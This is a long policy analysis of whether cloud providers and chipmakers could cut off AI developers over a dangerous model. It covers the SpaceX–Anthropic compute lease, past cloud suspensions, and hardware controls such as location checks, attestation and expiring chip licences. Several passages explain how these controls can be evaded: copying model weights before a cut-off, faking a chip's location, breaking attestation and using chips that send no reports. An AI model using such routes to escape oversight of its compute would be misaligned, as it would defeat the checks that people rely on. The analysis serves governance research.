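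It is doubtful whether the contract contains any such condition. The companies' press release did not mention one (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*), and the agreements are not public. When staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, asked whether SpaceX had considered filing them, the company's lawyers replied that the rules did not require it. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes that exchange and compares the two companies' filings.

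Musk's statement could be accurate even if the lease has no special clause. Once an initial period is over, either company can end the lease on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. SpaceX could use that right because it feared for humanity or because it wanted the chips. Later in May, Musk wrote that SpaceX "might need it back at some point" if compute became very scarce, while promising Anthropic a reasonable way out.

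If a harm clause does exist in the words Musk used, a third-party finding would often not meet it, because the AI must *engage in* harmful actions and outside researchers will often have shown only that it could help someone cause harm. Musk's phrase also doesn't specify how much harm is enough, what evidence SpaceX would need or whether Anthropic could reply. Gene Munster, an investor quoted by Roytburg, thought the provision mattered less than "who's running the provision". He put the chance of the deal lasting two years at 80%, and attributed the 20% chance that it wouldn't to Musk's habit of changing his mind.

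### How long the lease lasts

Published accounts disagree on how long the lease lasts. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported a three-year term, based on SpaceX's first public filing. A week later Musk described a 180-day lease, which The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treated as contradicting that report. SpaceX then amended its filing to add an initial term of three months, according to Malik's *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (2026).

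| Account | Payment | Length | How either side can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX's first public filing, 20 May | $1.25 billion a month, less in May and June | To May 2029 | 90 days' notice |
| Musk's posts, late May | Not mentioned | 180 days | 90 days' notice |
| SpaceX's final prospectus, 12 June | $1.25 billion a month, less in May and June | To May 2029 | 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
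| Anthropic's prospectus, 26 October | About $3.1 billion a month at full capacity | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another |

The accounts from May and June are probably compatible. Three months without a right to leave, followed by 90 days' notice, comes to about 180 days. On this reading, Musk gave the shortest time the lease could last and SpaceX's filings gave the longest. The Next Web, however, took him to mean that no one could give notice for the first 180 days. The contract is unpublished, so neither reading can be confirmed. The lease would be worth about $45 billion if it ran for three years and at most $7.5 billion if it ended after six months.

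By October the companies had enlarged the deal and postponed the date from which either could give notice to end it. Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, and expected SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December 2026. In early December, therefore, neither side can yet give notice. SpaceX could recover some of the compute by giving notice in April 2027 at the earliest, and Anthropic would keep the rest until as late as the end of May. Until January a harm clause, if there is one, would be more useful to SpaceX than it was in the summer, because SpaceX can't end the deal by giving notice.

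Cutting off a customer would also cost SpaceX more. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, about $5 billion. By late November, more than half of SpaceX's revenue came from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

But in June, SpaceX's lawyers had told the SEC that the business did not depend on Anthropic, because SpaceX could easily find other customers for the capacity, given the shortage, or use it for its own models. If they were right, cutting Anthropic off would cost SpaceX little. It would also move the chips to another frontier developer, quite possibly SpaceX itself, so the total amount of AI training in the world would stay about the same.

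Anthropic described losing compute as a business risk in its prospectus. Besides the 90-day exits, it warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs", according to Forlini. A supplier acting for that reason would not need a finding about safety, and Anthropic might struggle to tell a real safety concern from a pretext.

### What a cut-off leaves running

Anthropic has arranged its business so that no single supplier can stop it. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud services from Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX, Microsoft and smaller firms including Nscale and Lambda. SpaceX's share is at most about a quarter. Anthropic also spent years building software that spreads its work across four families of chips, from Amazon, Google,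 Nvidia and AMD. Few smaller developers could move between suppliers so easily.

Losing a large supplier would still hurt Anthropic. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, pointed out that contracted capacity does not necessarily have power and permits yet. Anthropic's other suppliers would not have hundreds of thousands of idle chips, and it might need months to replace the lost capacity.

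In the meantime, Anthropic could lose a large part of its compute and still keep its existing models on sale by postponing research. In the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and future models, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. So if one provider cut Anthropic off because a released model was dangerous, the most likely result would be a delay to the next model, while the dangerous one stayed available.

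The same difference between training and use applies to other developers. Training a frontier model takes at least tens of thousands of closely connected chips working together for weeks, and few sites in the world can do it. But a finished model can answer a user's question on one or a few servers, and a developer can spread those servers across many providers. A cut-off is therefore most effective against a developer that relies on one provider and is in the middle of a training run, a description that fits start-ups better than the companies with the most capable models.

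Google, Meta and SpaceX, three of the five leading American developers, could largely ignore a cloud cut-off because they train in their own data centres. Anthropic is moving in the same direction, and says it wants to depend less on its competitors. Since about the end of September it has been signing leases for a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which outside partners find the land and power and manage the buildings. The rent will total $125.2 billion over five years. The new landlords will have less reason than Amazon or Google to want Anthropic to fail, and probably fewer people who could judge a report about its models.

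The hardest problem for any provider is that a customer can copy its model elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Sending it takes less than half an hour at ten gigabits a second, which is slow for a data centre. The 24 hours Google allows for correcting a breach would be ample time to copy the model, and a careful developer will have made copies long before anyone complains. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own machines, and closing the developer's account does not stop them.

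## When cloud providers have cut customers off, and why

Cloud companies rarely explain why they suspend an account, but four disputes became public enough to show who complained, what the provider knew, who checked it and how the dispute ended. None of the four customers was an AI developer. The most useful case is the last, in which Microsoft acted on a newspaper's findings about an Israeli intelligence unit.

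### Amazon and WikiLeaks, 2010

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents, began releasing American diplomatic cables from a collection of about 250,000. Attackers flooded the site with traffic, so WikiLeaks moved it to Amazon's servers, which could absorb the attack. Within days the office of Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, called Amazon, and Amazon stopped hosting the site. Schwartz (2010) quotes Lieberman's statement that Amazon had told his staff of the decision that morning and that he wished it had acted earlier.

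Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted its decision to stop hosting WikiLeaks. In a statement reproduced in *Amazon Issues Statement on WikiLeaks* (2010), it said WikiLeaks had broken its terms because it did not own the rights to the cables and could not credibly have redacted 250,000 documents well enough to keep innocent people out of danger. James Ball, a journalist who volunteered for WikiLeaks, replied that the site had published only about 300 cables by then, and that news organisations had redacted all of them. Amazon's point about danger therefore depended on what WikiLeaks might publish later.

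The senator's call probably mattered whatever Amazon's reasons were. Schwartz pointed out that anyone with a credit card could open an Amazon account, so managers might not have looked at the WikiLeaks site until someone powerful asked about it. No one has reported that Amazon consulted an outside expert before it acted. WikiLeaks accused the company of lying, moved to European hosts and kept publishing the cables.

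### Amazon and Parler, 2021

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, did little to moderate what its users posted. According to *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, Amazon had told Parler several times that some posts broke its acceptable-use policy. On 6 January 2021 supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol, and on 10 January Amazon suspended Parler's service.

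Amazon had known about the posts on Parler before the riot, so new evidence does not fully explain why it cut Parler off when it did. The riot made threats on the site more credible and hosting them more embarrassing, and both probably influenced Amazon.

Parler sued and asked a federal court to order Amazon to restore its service. It argued that Amazon had broken the contract and had acted for political reasons to favour Twitter, a larger rival. It did not deny that its users' posts violated Amazon's policy, and said only that it was working on the problem. On 21 January Judge Barbara Rothstein refused the request. She held that Parler was unlikely to prove its claims and that this was "not a close call", according to The Westerner's *Parler loses bid to require Amazon to restore service* (2021), a blog's repost of a news report. She also rejected the idea that the public interest required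 Amazon to host violent content.

The ruling was preliminary, and Parler could continue its lawsuit. It is also a limited precedent for AI, because Parler had conceded the breach. If an AI developer denied breaking any term, a judge would have much more to decide.

The suspension did Parler a lot of damage. On the day of the ruling, it had only a bare-bones web page, which it ran through a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle*). It returned with a new host in mid-February, about five weeks after Amazon suspended it.

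### Microsoft and Nayara Energy, 2025

On 18 July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Microsoft cut off Nayara's email, Teams and other services on 28 July, according to Rediff (2025). Nayara also lost access to its own data. It said that Microsoft had relied on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, as S&P Global reported, and petitioned the Delhi High Court the same day. It also argued that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension. It turned to Rediff, an Indian provider, for email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

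Microsoft restored all of Nayara's services at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, before the hearing. Nayara announced that the court had decided the case in its favour, but Thyagarajan, in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, reported that Nayara had withdrawn its petition. Either way, no judge ruled on whether the sanctions required Microsoft to act. Microsoft said it was in talks with the EU but did not explain what had changed in two days. Nayara had about 8% of India's refining capacity, so the Indian authorities had a reason to care.

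In this case Microsoft had a legal duty, which compute providers lack for dangerous models, and a government had already decided who the target was. Microsoft still reversed its decision within 48 hours. A provider that had to decide for itself whether a customer was dangerous would have less to support its decision when the customer objected.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025

Unit 8200 is Israel's signals intelligence agency, the counterpart of America's National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian*, working with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The report drew on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside Israeli intelligence. According to Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, the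 unit had turned to Microsoft because it thought its own systems could not cope with the calls of an entire population. The recordings took up as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a later *Guardian* report reprinted by the Irish Examiner.

Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military. In a statement that May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that the defence ministry had broken its terms, after reviewing the work internally, interviewing dozens of employees and hiring an outside firm to gather more facts.

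The first review may have failed because it relied on people close to the customer. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that senior people at Microsoft feared some staff in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters about what they knew. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. The head of Microsoft's Israeli business left in May 2026, and according to the Israeli newspaper Globes his departure followed an internal investigation. Microsoft's published summary of the inquiry mentions none of this.

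#### The second review

On 15 August, nine days after the article, Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from technical consultants. The reviewers read Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy.

These records showed that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services, which matched part of the newspaper's account, but they could not show what was in the files. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), a message to staff, Microsoft's president thanked *The Guardian* because its sources had information "we could not access". Microsoft therefore acted without confirming for itself that the files were recordings of phone calls. On that point it had the newspaper's sources and whatever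 the ministry said in reply.

Smith announced the cut-off on 25 September, 50 days after the article and before Covington had finished investigating. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but continued its other work for Israel, such as cybersecurity. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, Microsoft said it had discussed the decision with the ministry and given officials a chance to show that their use complied with its terms. It also reported that Covington's findings had not changed.

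#### What the cut-off achieved

Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft acted. Sources told *The Guardian* that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the article, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Israeli military officials told local journalists that they had expected the decision, backed up the data and suffered no operational damage. They would probably say so even if it were untrue, but the early transfer makes it believable. The weights of a trillion-parameter model are about one four-thousandth the reported size of the Unit 8200 archive, so a developer that expected a cut-off could copy them far more easily.

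Microsoft also lost business. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), which cites Globes, the ministry has moved large parts of its cloud systems to Amazon and Google and wants a smaller Microsoft contract from the end of 2026. Amazon and Google had agreed to build data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data out of reach of foreign regulators. Microsoft's restrictions may also have affected a case in an American court. The Yeshiva World, a small outlet, reports in *Evidence at Risk* that they have complicated the use of six recordings as evidence against a man accused of joining the Hamas attack of October 2023.

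#### How close the parallel is

The case shows that a cloud provider can act on a third party's finding about something the provider itself cannot see. But it took a major newspaper, leaked documents, employee protests and investor pressure to make the provider act, and few researchers with a worrying result about a model could draw on all of these.

Microsoft also faced an easier question than a provider would with a dangerous model. Its terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so it only had to determine whether the customer was doing it, and it could check part of the newspaper's story against its billing records. Standard terms and billing records help far less in judging what a model could do.

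A finding about an AI model that is on sale is easier to verify in one respect, because the researcher can hand over the prompts and the provider's staff can repeat the test in an afternoon. Microsoft had no such way to test what sources told *The Guardian*.

The company has since opened an anonymous reporting channel, Trusted Technology Review, but only for employees. It has also introduced closer scrutiny of national security contracts before signing and clearer ways to escalate concerns. Berger, a researcher at Stanford Law School, argues that the law on how private firms should make such decisions is still underdeveloped, and suggests that American lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say in them.

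### The Pentagon's label on Anthropic, 2026

Anthropic had opposed the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from its systems and contracts. The three largest cloud companies then had to decide whether to keep selling Anthropic's models.

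By 6 March, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had all said they would keep selling Claude for work that did not involve the Pentagon (*Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work*, 2026). Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the designation first. Anthropic's chief executive said the designation covered only the use of Claude as a "direct part of" military contracts (Fortune, 2026). On 10 March, Amazon said it was helping customers move their Pentagon work to other models on its cloud (Lamba, *Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others*, 2026).

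The companies did only what the designation required. None said publicly whether it thought Claude was a risk. All three sold Claude and had good commercial reasons to prefer the narrow reading of the designation, though their lawyers may well have reached that reading anyway.

The courts have since disagreed about the designation, which Hegseth had based on two statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that his use of one was unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for criticising the government. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld his use of the other by two votes to one. Lin's ruling was still in effect then, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

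The appeals court's reasoning could affect cloud providers too. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association, explains that the majority required no hostile motive. What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that a contractor could now count as a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. On that reading, a cloud company that reserved the right to suspend a military customer on safety grounds might also count as a risk. If Unit 8200 had been American, Microsoft might have faced the same problem when it disabled the unit's services.

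No compute provider appears to have publicly cut off a frontier developer in 2026. SpaceX expanded its lease to Anthropic after Elon Musk talked about reclaiming the compute, and the June shutdown of Fable and Mythos followed a government order.

### What set off each decision

| Case | Who complained | Evidence the provider had | Who checked it | Speed | What stopped | Reversed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
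| Amazon and WikiLeaks, 2010 | A senator's office | The cables and WikiLeaks' plans for them | Amazon | Days after the site arrived | Hosting | No |
| Amazon and Parler, 2021 | Amazon, amid public anger | Posts that Parler admitted broke the rules | Amazon, then a judge at a preliminary stage | Four days after the riot | Hosting | No |
| Microsoft and Nayara, 2025 | The EU, through sanctions | The sanctions list | Microsoft | Ten days after the sanctions | Email, messaging, access to data | Yes, in two days |
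| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Journalists, then staff and investors | Press reports and Microsoft's business records | An outside law firm | 50 days after the article | Some storage and AI services | No |
| Cloud sellers and Claude, 2026 | The US Defense Secretary | The designation | Company lawyers, on its scope only | Within a week | Claude for Pentagon work | None reported |

Public pressure, sanctions, a government designation or a breach of terms prompted each of these decisions. In these cases, no provider asked technical experts how dangerous a technology was and acted on the answer. Amazon came closest when it predicted that the WikiLeaks cables would endanger people, but it reached that view within days, and WikiLeaks disputed the facts behind it.

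Microsoft's decision on Unit 8200 was the slowest and the most carefully checked. It took seven weeks, and an outside firm examined the evidence. That pace might be acceptable for a developer in the middle of a long training run, but it would be far too slow if people were already using a model to break into computers.

These five cases cannot show how often providers cut customers off, or their usual reasons for doing so. The public heard about them because the customers were famous, went to court or were being investigated by journalists. A start-up that lost its servers over a safety concern would have good reason to keep quiet while it looked for investors and another host, and its provider would normally owe it confidentiality. Some providers may also have turned away customers that worried them before signing anything. Cutting off one of the largest developers would be much harder to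 hide, since its products would slow down or it would have to tell its investors.

Even mistaken suspensions mostly become public when the customer complains. In June 2026 Railway, a company that hosts other firms' applications, said that Google Cloud had wrongly suspended its account without warning, causing a major outage (Hale 2026, *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*).

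## What chipmakers can control before and after a sale

A cloud provider can cut off a customer within minutes because it keeps the machines. A chipmaker sells its chips, so most of its power is over those it has not yet delivered. After delivery, it has only weak control, through software and repairs. Engineers have proposed building stronger controls into the chips themselves, but chipmakers have so far adopted only the simplest of these ideas.

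### Allocation and refusal

Nvidia cannot meet demand for its newest chips, so it decides who gets them first. Buyers order months ahead, often from manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro that build the chips into servers. They take delivery in batches as each data centre gets its power and cooling. Nvidia can therefore slow a project without refusing an order, by moving the customer back in the queue. An outsider would struggle to tell this from an ordinary shortage.

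*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that neoclouds, newer cloud companies that mainly buy Nvidia chips and rent them out, must now tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates them any chips. Nvidia can also reportedly take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements. If the report is right, the requirements also matter for safety, because a developer that Nvidia refused to supply could otherwise rent the same chips from a neocloud. A chipmaker that knew each neocloud's customers could threaten to stop supplying any neocloud that rented chips to that developer.

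A chipmaker can stop shipments within days. On 19 November 2026 a new American rule began to require export licences for advanced chips going to several South-East Asian countries. A week later, Dell and Supermicro were telling buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times based on the Financial Times. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

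A chipmaker could just as quickly refuse to supply a developer because its model was dangerous, but the effect would be gradual because the developer would keep the chips it had. If the developer had planned to double its compute every year and all its suppliers stopped delivering today, it would have half the compute it had planned after one year and a quarter after two. It could still train any model its existing chips could handle. Colossus 1, the SpaceX data centre that Anthropic rents, could perform about 2.5 × 10^27 operations in a year on the assumptions used earlier, which is 25 times the threshold in California's SB 53. A refusal therefore limits the models a developer trains over the next year or two, but has almost no effect on a model it has already finished.

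Withholding chips also works better against some developers than others. SpaceX fills its data centres with Nvidia chips and would struggle badly without them, whereas Google could carry on with its own.

Competition law can make it harder for a company as large as Nvidia to cut off a customer. In *United Brands* (1978), the EU's highest court held that a dominant company may not stop supplying a long-standing customer whose orders are normal. A court might accept a serious safety finding as a justification, but a chipmaker that relied on one would bear the expense of testing that argument.

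### Chip factories and their machines

A refusal further up the supply chain affects more companies and takes longer to reach them. TSMC could stop making a designer's chips, but that would cut off all the designer's customers. Google is the closest to an exception because it designs chips and trains its own models on them, but Anthropic uses those chips too. An advanced chip takes several months to make, so developers would keep receiving servers for a while after the factory stopped.

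ASML's refusals take even longer to have an effect, because a factory needs many months to install a new machine and bring it up to full output. Governments already bar ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, lists such controls among those that governments can use today. The controls work because few factories make advanced chips (fewer than two dozen worldwide in 2023), and they will weaken as more companies and countries learn to make such chips.

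ASML may also be able to switch off machines it has already sold. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Even without a remote switch, ASML could achieve much the same effect by withdrawing its engineers and spare parts, since the machines need constant maintenance.

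Switching off a chipmaking machine would be a poor way to constrain one dangerous model. It would stop the factory making chips for phones as well as for AI, and every chip already in a data centre would keep running. The reported plan was meant for a war, when the aim would be to stop the whole factory.

### Drivers, repairs and support

A chip needs a driver, the software an operating system uses to control it, and firmware, the software that runs on the chip itself. The chipmaker updates both to fix faults and close security holes. If the chipmaker stopped issuing updates, the chips would keep working with the versions already installed, and operators of large data centres often already run the same tested version for months.

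Losing support would harm a developer gradually. It would be exposed to newly discovered security holes, and its chips would run new kinds of model less efficiently. It would also have trouble replacing broken parts, which is probably the most serious problem in a large data centre. Meta blamed hardware for about three-quarters of the interruptions to its Llama 3 training run. But a frontier developer's engineers can write much of their own software, so it could probably manage without support for many months.

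A chipmaker could in principle use an update to stop its chips doing certain kinds of work. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it released a graphics card that detected the mining of a cryptocurrency and slowed it by about half, to leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit in some machines, and miners later found ways around the limits on other cards. An AI developer would have even more reason to get around such a limit. The developer and other customers would also stop installing updates as soon as they suspected that one contained a restriction, and would then miss security fixes.

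### Checking where a chip is

The most developed on-chip proposal is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, the time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

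A chip that answers a server within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres from it. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there. The chip's owner could add delay to make it seem farther away, but not closer. Measurements from several servers in different places narrow down the chip's location.

This needs little new equipment. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers around the world would cost under $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has the protected area a chip needs to keep its key secret.

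Nvidia already has software of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. It estimates chips' locations from communication delays and data that the servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, less than half the number in Colossus 1 alone. Customers run the free software themselves and can use the results to satisfy American export auditors.

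Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) summarises the limits of location checks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Singapore from China but not from the data centres just across the water in Malaysia. A well-resourced adversary could fake a chip's location, most obviously by extracting its secret key and answering from a permitted country. An owner could also keep the chip off the internet, although its failure to respond might prompt an inspection.

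The larger gap is that a location check cannot show who is using the chip or what it is running. A Chinese company can rent a chip that never leaves Malaysia, and a chip in the right place may be running a dangerous model.

### Signed reports of what a chip has run

Recent Nvidia chips can prove which firmware they are running. Each chip has a key burned into it at the factory. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware carries Nvidia's signature, then uses the key to sign a record of the versions and settings in use. A remote server compares the record with a list of approved values. Fleet Intelligence uses this process, called attestation, and supports three generations of chips, according to Converge Digest. A second-hand account in Voltgrid News says that only the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can produce the signed records.

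Researchers would like to extend these reports to cover the work the chips do as well as their firmware. A developer could then prove to a regulator that a training run had stayed below a set number of operations, or that a model had passed a particular safety test, without handing over its weights or data. The reports might also help to settle disputes over a third party's finding. If a developer claimed to have fixed a model, a signed report could show that the version it was selling was the repaired one it had tested.

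A regulator cannot yet get such proof for a frontier model. Training one takes thousands of chips, and Ansari reported in April 2026 that the protected processing on Nvidia's chips did not yet work across more than one chip. Another method depends less on the hardware. The developer keeps its checkpoints and a record of the data it used between them, and an inspector repeats a few stretches of the training on trusted machines and checks whether the results match. Ansari judges that this still needs research, partly because nobody has shown how to do it both securely and cheaply.

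Attackers have repeatedly broken similar protections in Intel's processors, for example by measuring how long a task takes. A developer could also do part of its training on chips that send no reports. Even an accurate report can be misleading, because a developer can make a model more capable without a large training run by adjusting an existing model, training a small model to copy a larger one, or giving a finished model more computing time for each answer.

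### Licences that expire

The strongest proposal is a chip that works only with a current licence. The chip counts its operations or the elapsed time, and when its allowance runs out, it slows down or stops unless it receives a new licence, signed with a key that the licensing authority holds. A scheme described by the research organisation RAND would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its speed. Intel has sold processors on a similar principle, with some features locked until the customer paid for them.

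In the most detailed design, which Ansari attributes to James Petrie, thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip. Each controls an essential circuit and checks the licence separately, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Each block takes about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand would take 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An alternative design puts a single guard processor in a sealed case with the AI chip and destroys the chip's secrets if someone opens the case. This is easier to protect physically, but its security depends on one component.

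No chipmaker sells an AI chip that works like this, although some of the parts exist. The H100 has the keys, signed firmware, and counters that record its operations. Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a licence because software can access them. He cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop a proper version, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If they had started in December 2026, enough would be in use some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

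Until then, a developer could avoid the system by using older chips, which would keep working without a licence. After that, it would need a stolen signing key, or the equipment and skill to alter the chips physically, which a government might have but most companies would not.

Of the on-chip proposals, only the licence would let someone outside the data centre stop chips that a developer already owned. It would not settle who should have that power. The licensing authority would also need a way to learn of a dangerous model and judge whether the information was correct.

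### Nvidia's rejection of kill switches

Nvidia has publicly opposed any remote off-switch. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over the H20, a less powerful chip made to comply with American limits on sales to China. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's statement, which referred to "serious security issues" and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. The regulator may have been treating a proposal as an existing feature. Two months earlier, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, and had said that the technology for them existed.

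Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied within days in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which the company published in English and Chinese. He said that Nvidia's chips had none of these things and should not have them. He was responding both to Beijing, which suspected that the chips had such features, and to Washington, which was considering whether to require some of them. Nvidia also urged American policymakers to drop the idea of tracking chips through their hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

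Nvidia's position on tracking then softened. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, still called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, Foster had nothing in writing, and he wants the bill to pass. But Nvidia's next step makes his account easier to believe.

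On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It had been under pressure for weeks over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang had resigned as chief executive earlier that month, after reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the board had reinstated him on 23 November. The announcement did not include a start date or the consequences for a neocloud that refused.

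This does not strictly contradict what Nvidia said in 2025. Reber had accepted optional software that the user controls, and Fleet Intelligence reports on chips but cannot stop them. But the software is hardly optional for a neocloud that has to run it to buy chips.

### Is an off-switch a security hole?

Reber mainly argued that a remote off-switch would be a single point of failure. Nvidia's chips are in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as data centres, and anyone who got control of the switch could turn them off. He cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency promoted in 1993. It let the government recover the keys to people's encrypted messages, and researchers soon found flaws that let users tamper with the system. Ansari thinks the biggest obstacle is political, because many countries would refuse to depend on chips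 that another country could turn off.

The argument is strong against a secret switch with one key that works on every chip, but few of the proposals involve one. A location check has no switch, and a licensing rule could cover only the chips in large AI data centres and exclude those in hospital scanners. A single point of trust is also not entirely new, since Nvidia's chips already accept any firmware that carries Nvidia's signature. A thief who stole the signing key could write harmful firmware that the chips would accept, but the chips' owners would still have to install it, which is some protection.

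Advocates also propose sharing the authority, so that a licence needs signatures from several governments or organisations. This protects against theft, but the more signatures an expiring licence needs for renewal, the fewer refusals it takes to stop the chips. Suppose there are five keyholders and a renewal needs three signatures. A thief must steal three keys to forge a licence, and three keyholders must refuse to sign before the chips stop. If a renewal needs four signatures, forgery is harder, but two refusals are enough to stop every chip in the system. If chips instead keep running until they receive a signed order to stop, requiring more signatures makes them harder to stop, even for a good reason.

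The licence's length involves a similar choice. With a one-day licence, the authority could act quickly on a warning, but every data centre would depend on daily renewals. A one-year licence would survive a long breakdown, but might also let a dangerous model run for a year. Ansari notes that designers have proposed shared control only in outline and have built no prototype. They have therefore shown, in reply to Reber, that a safer design is possible, but not yet that anyone can build one.

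### The Chip Security Act and its companions

In early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The House and Senate had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). This was the first time he had signalled support for such measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico.

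| Bill | What it would do |
| --- | --- |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
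| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied countries 150 days to bring in matching controls |

None of the three had become law by 4 December. Congress could still drop them, as it did with a similar measure in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Senators reminded Huang of this at a hearing on 3 December, where he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

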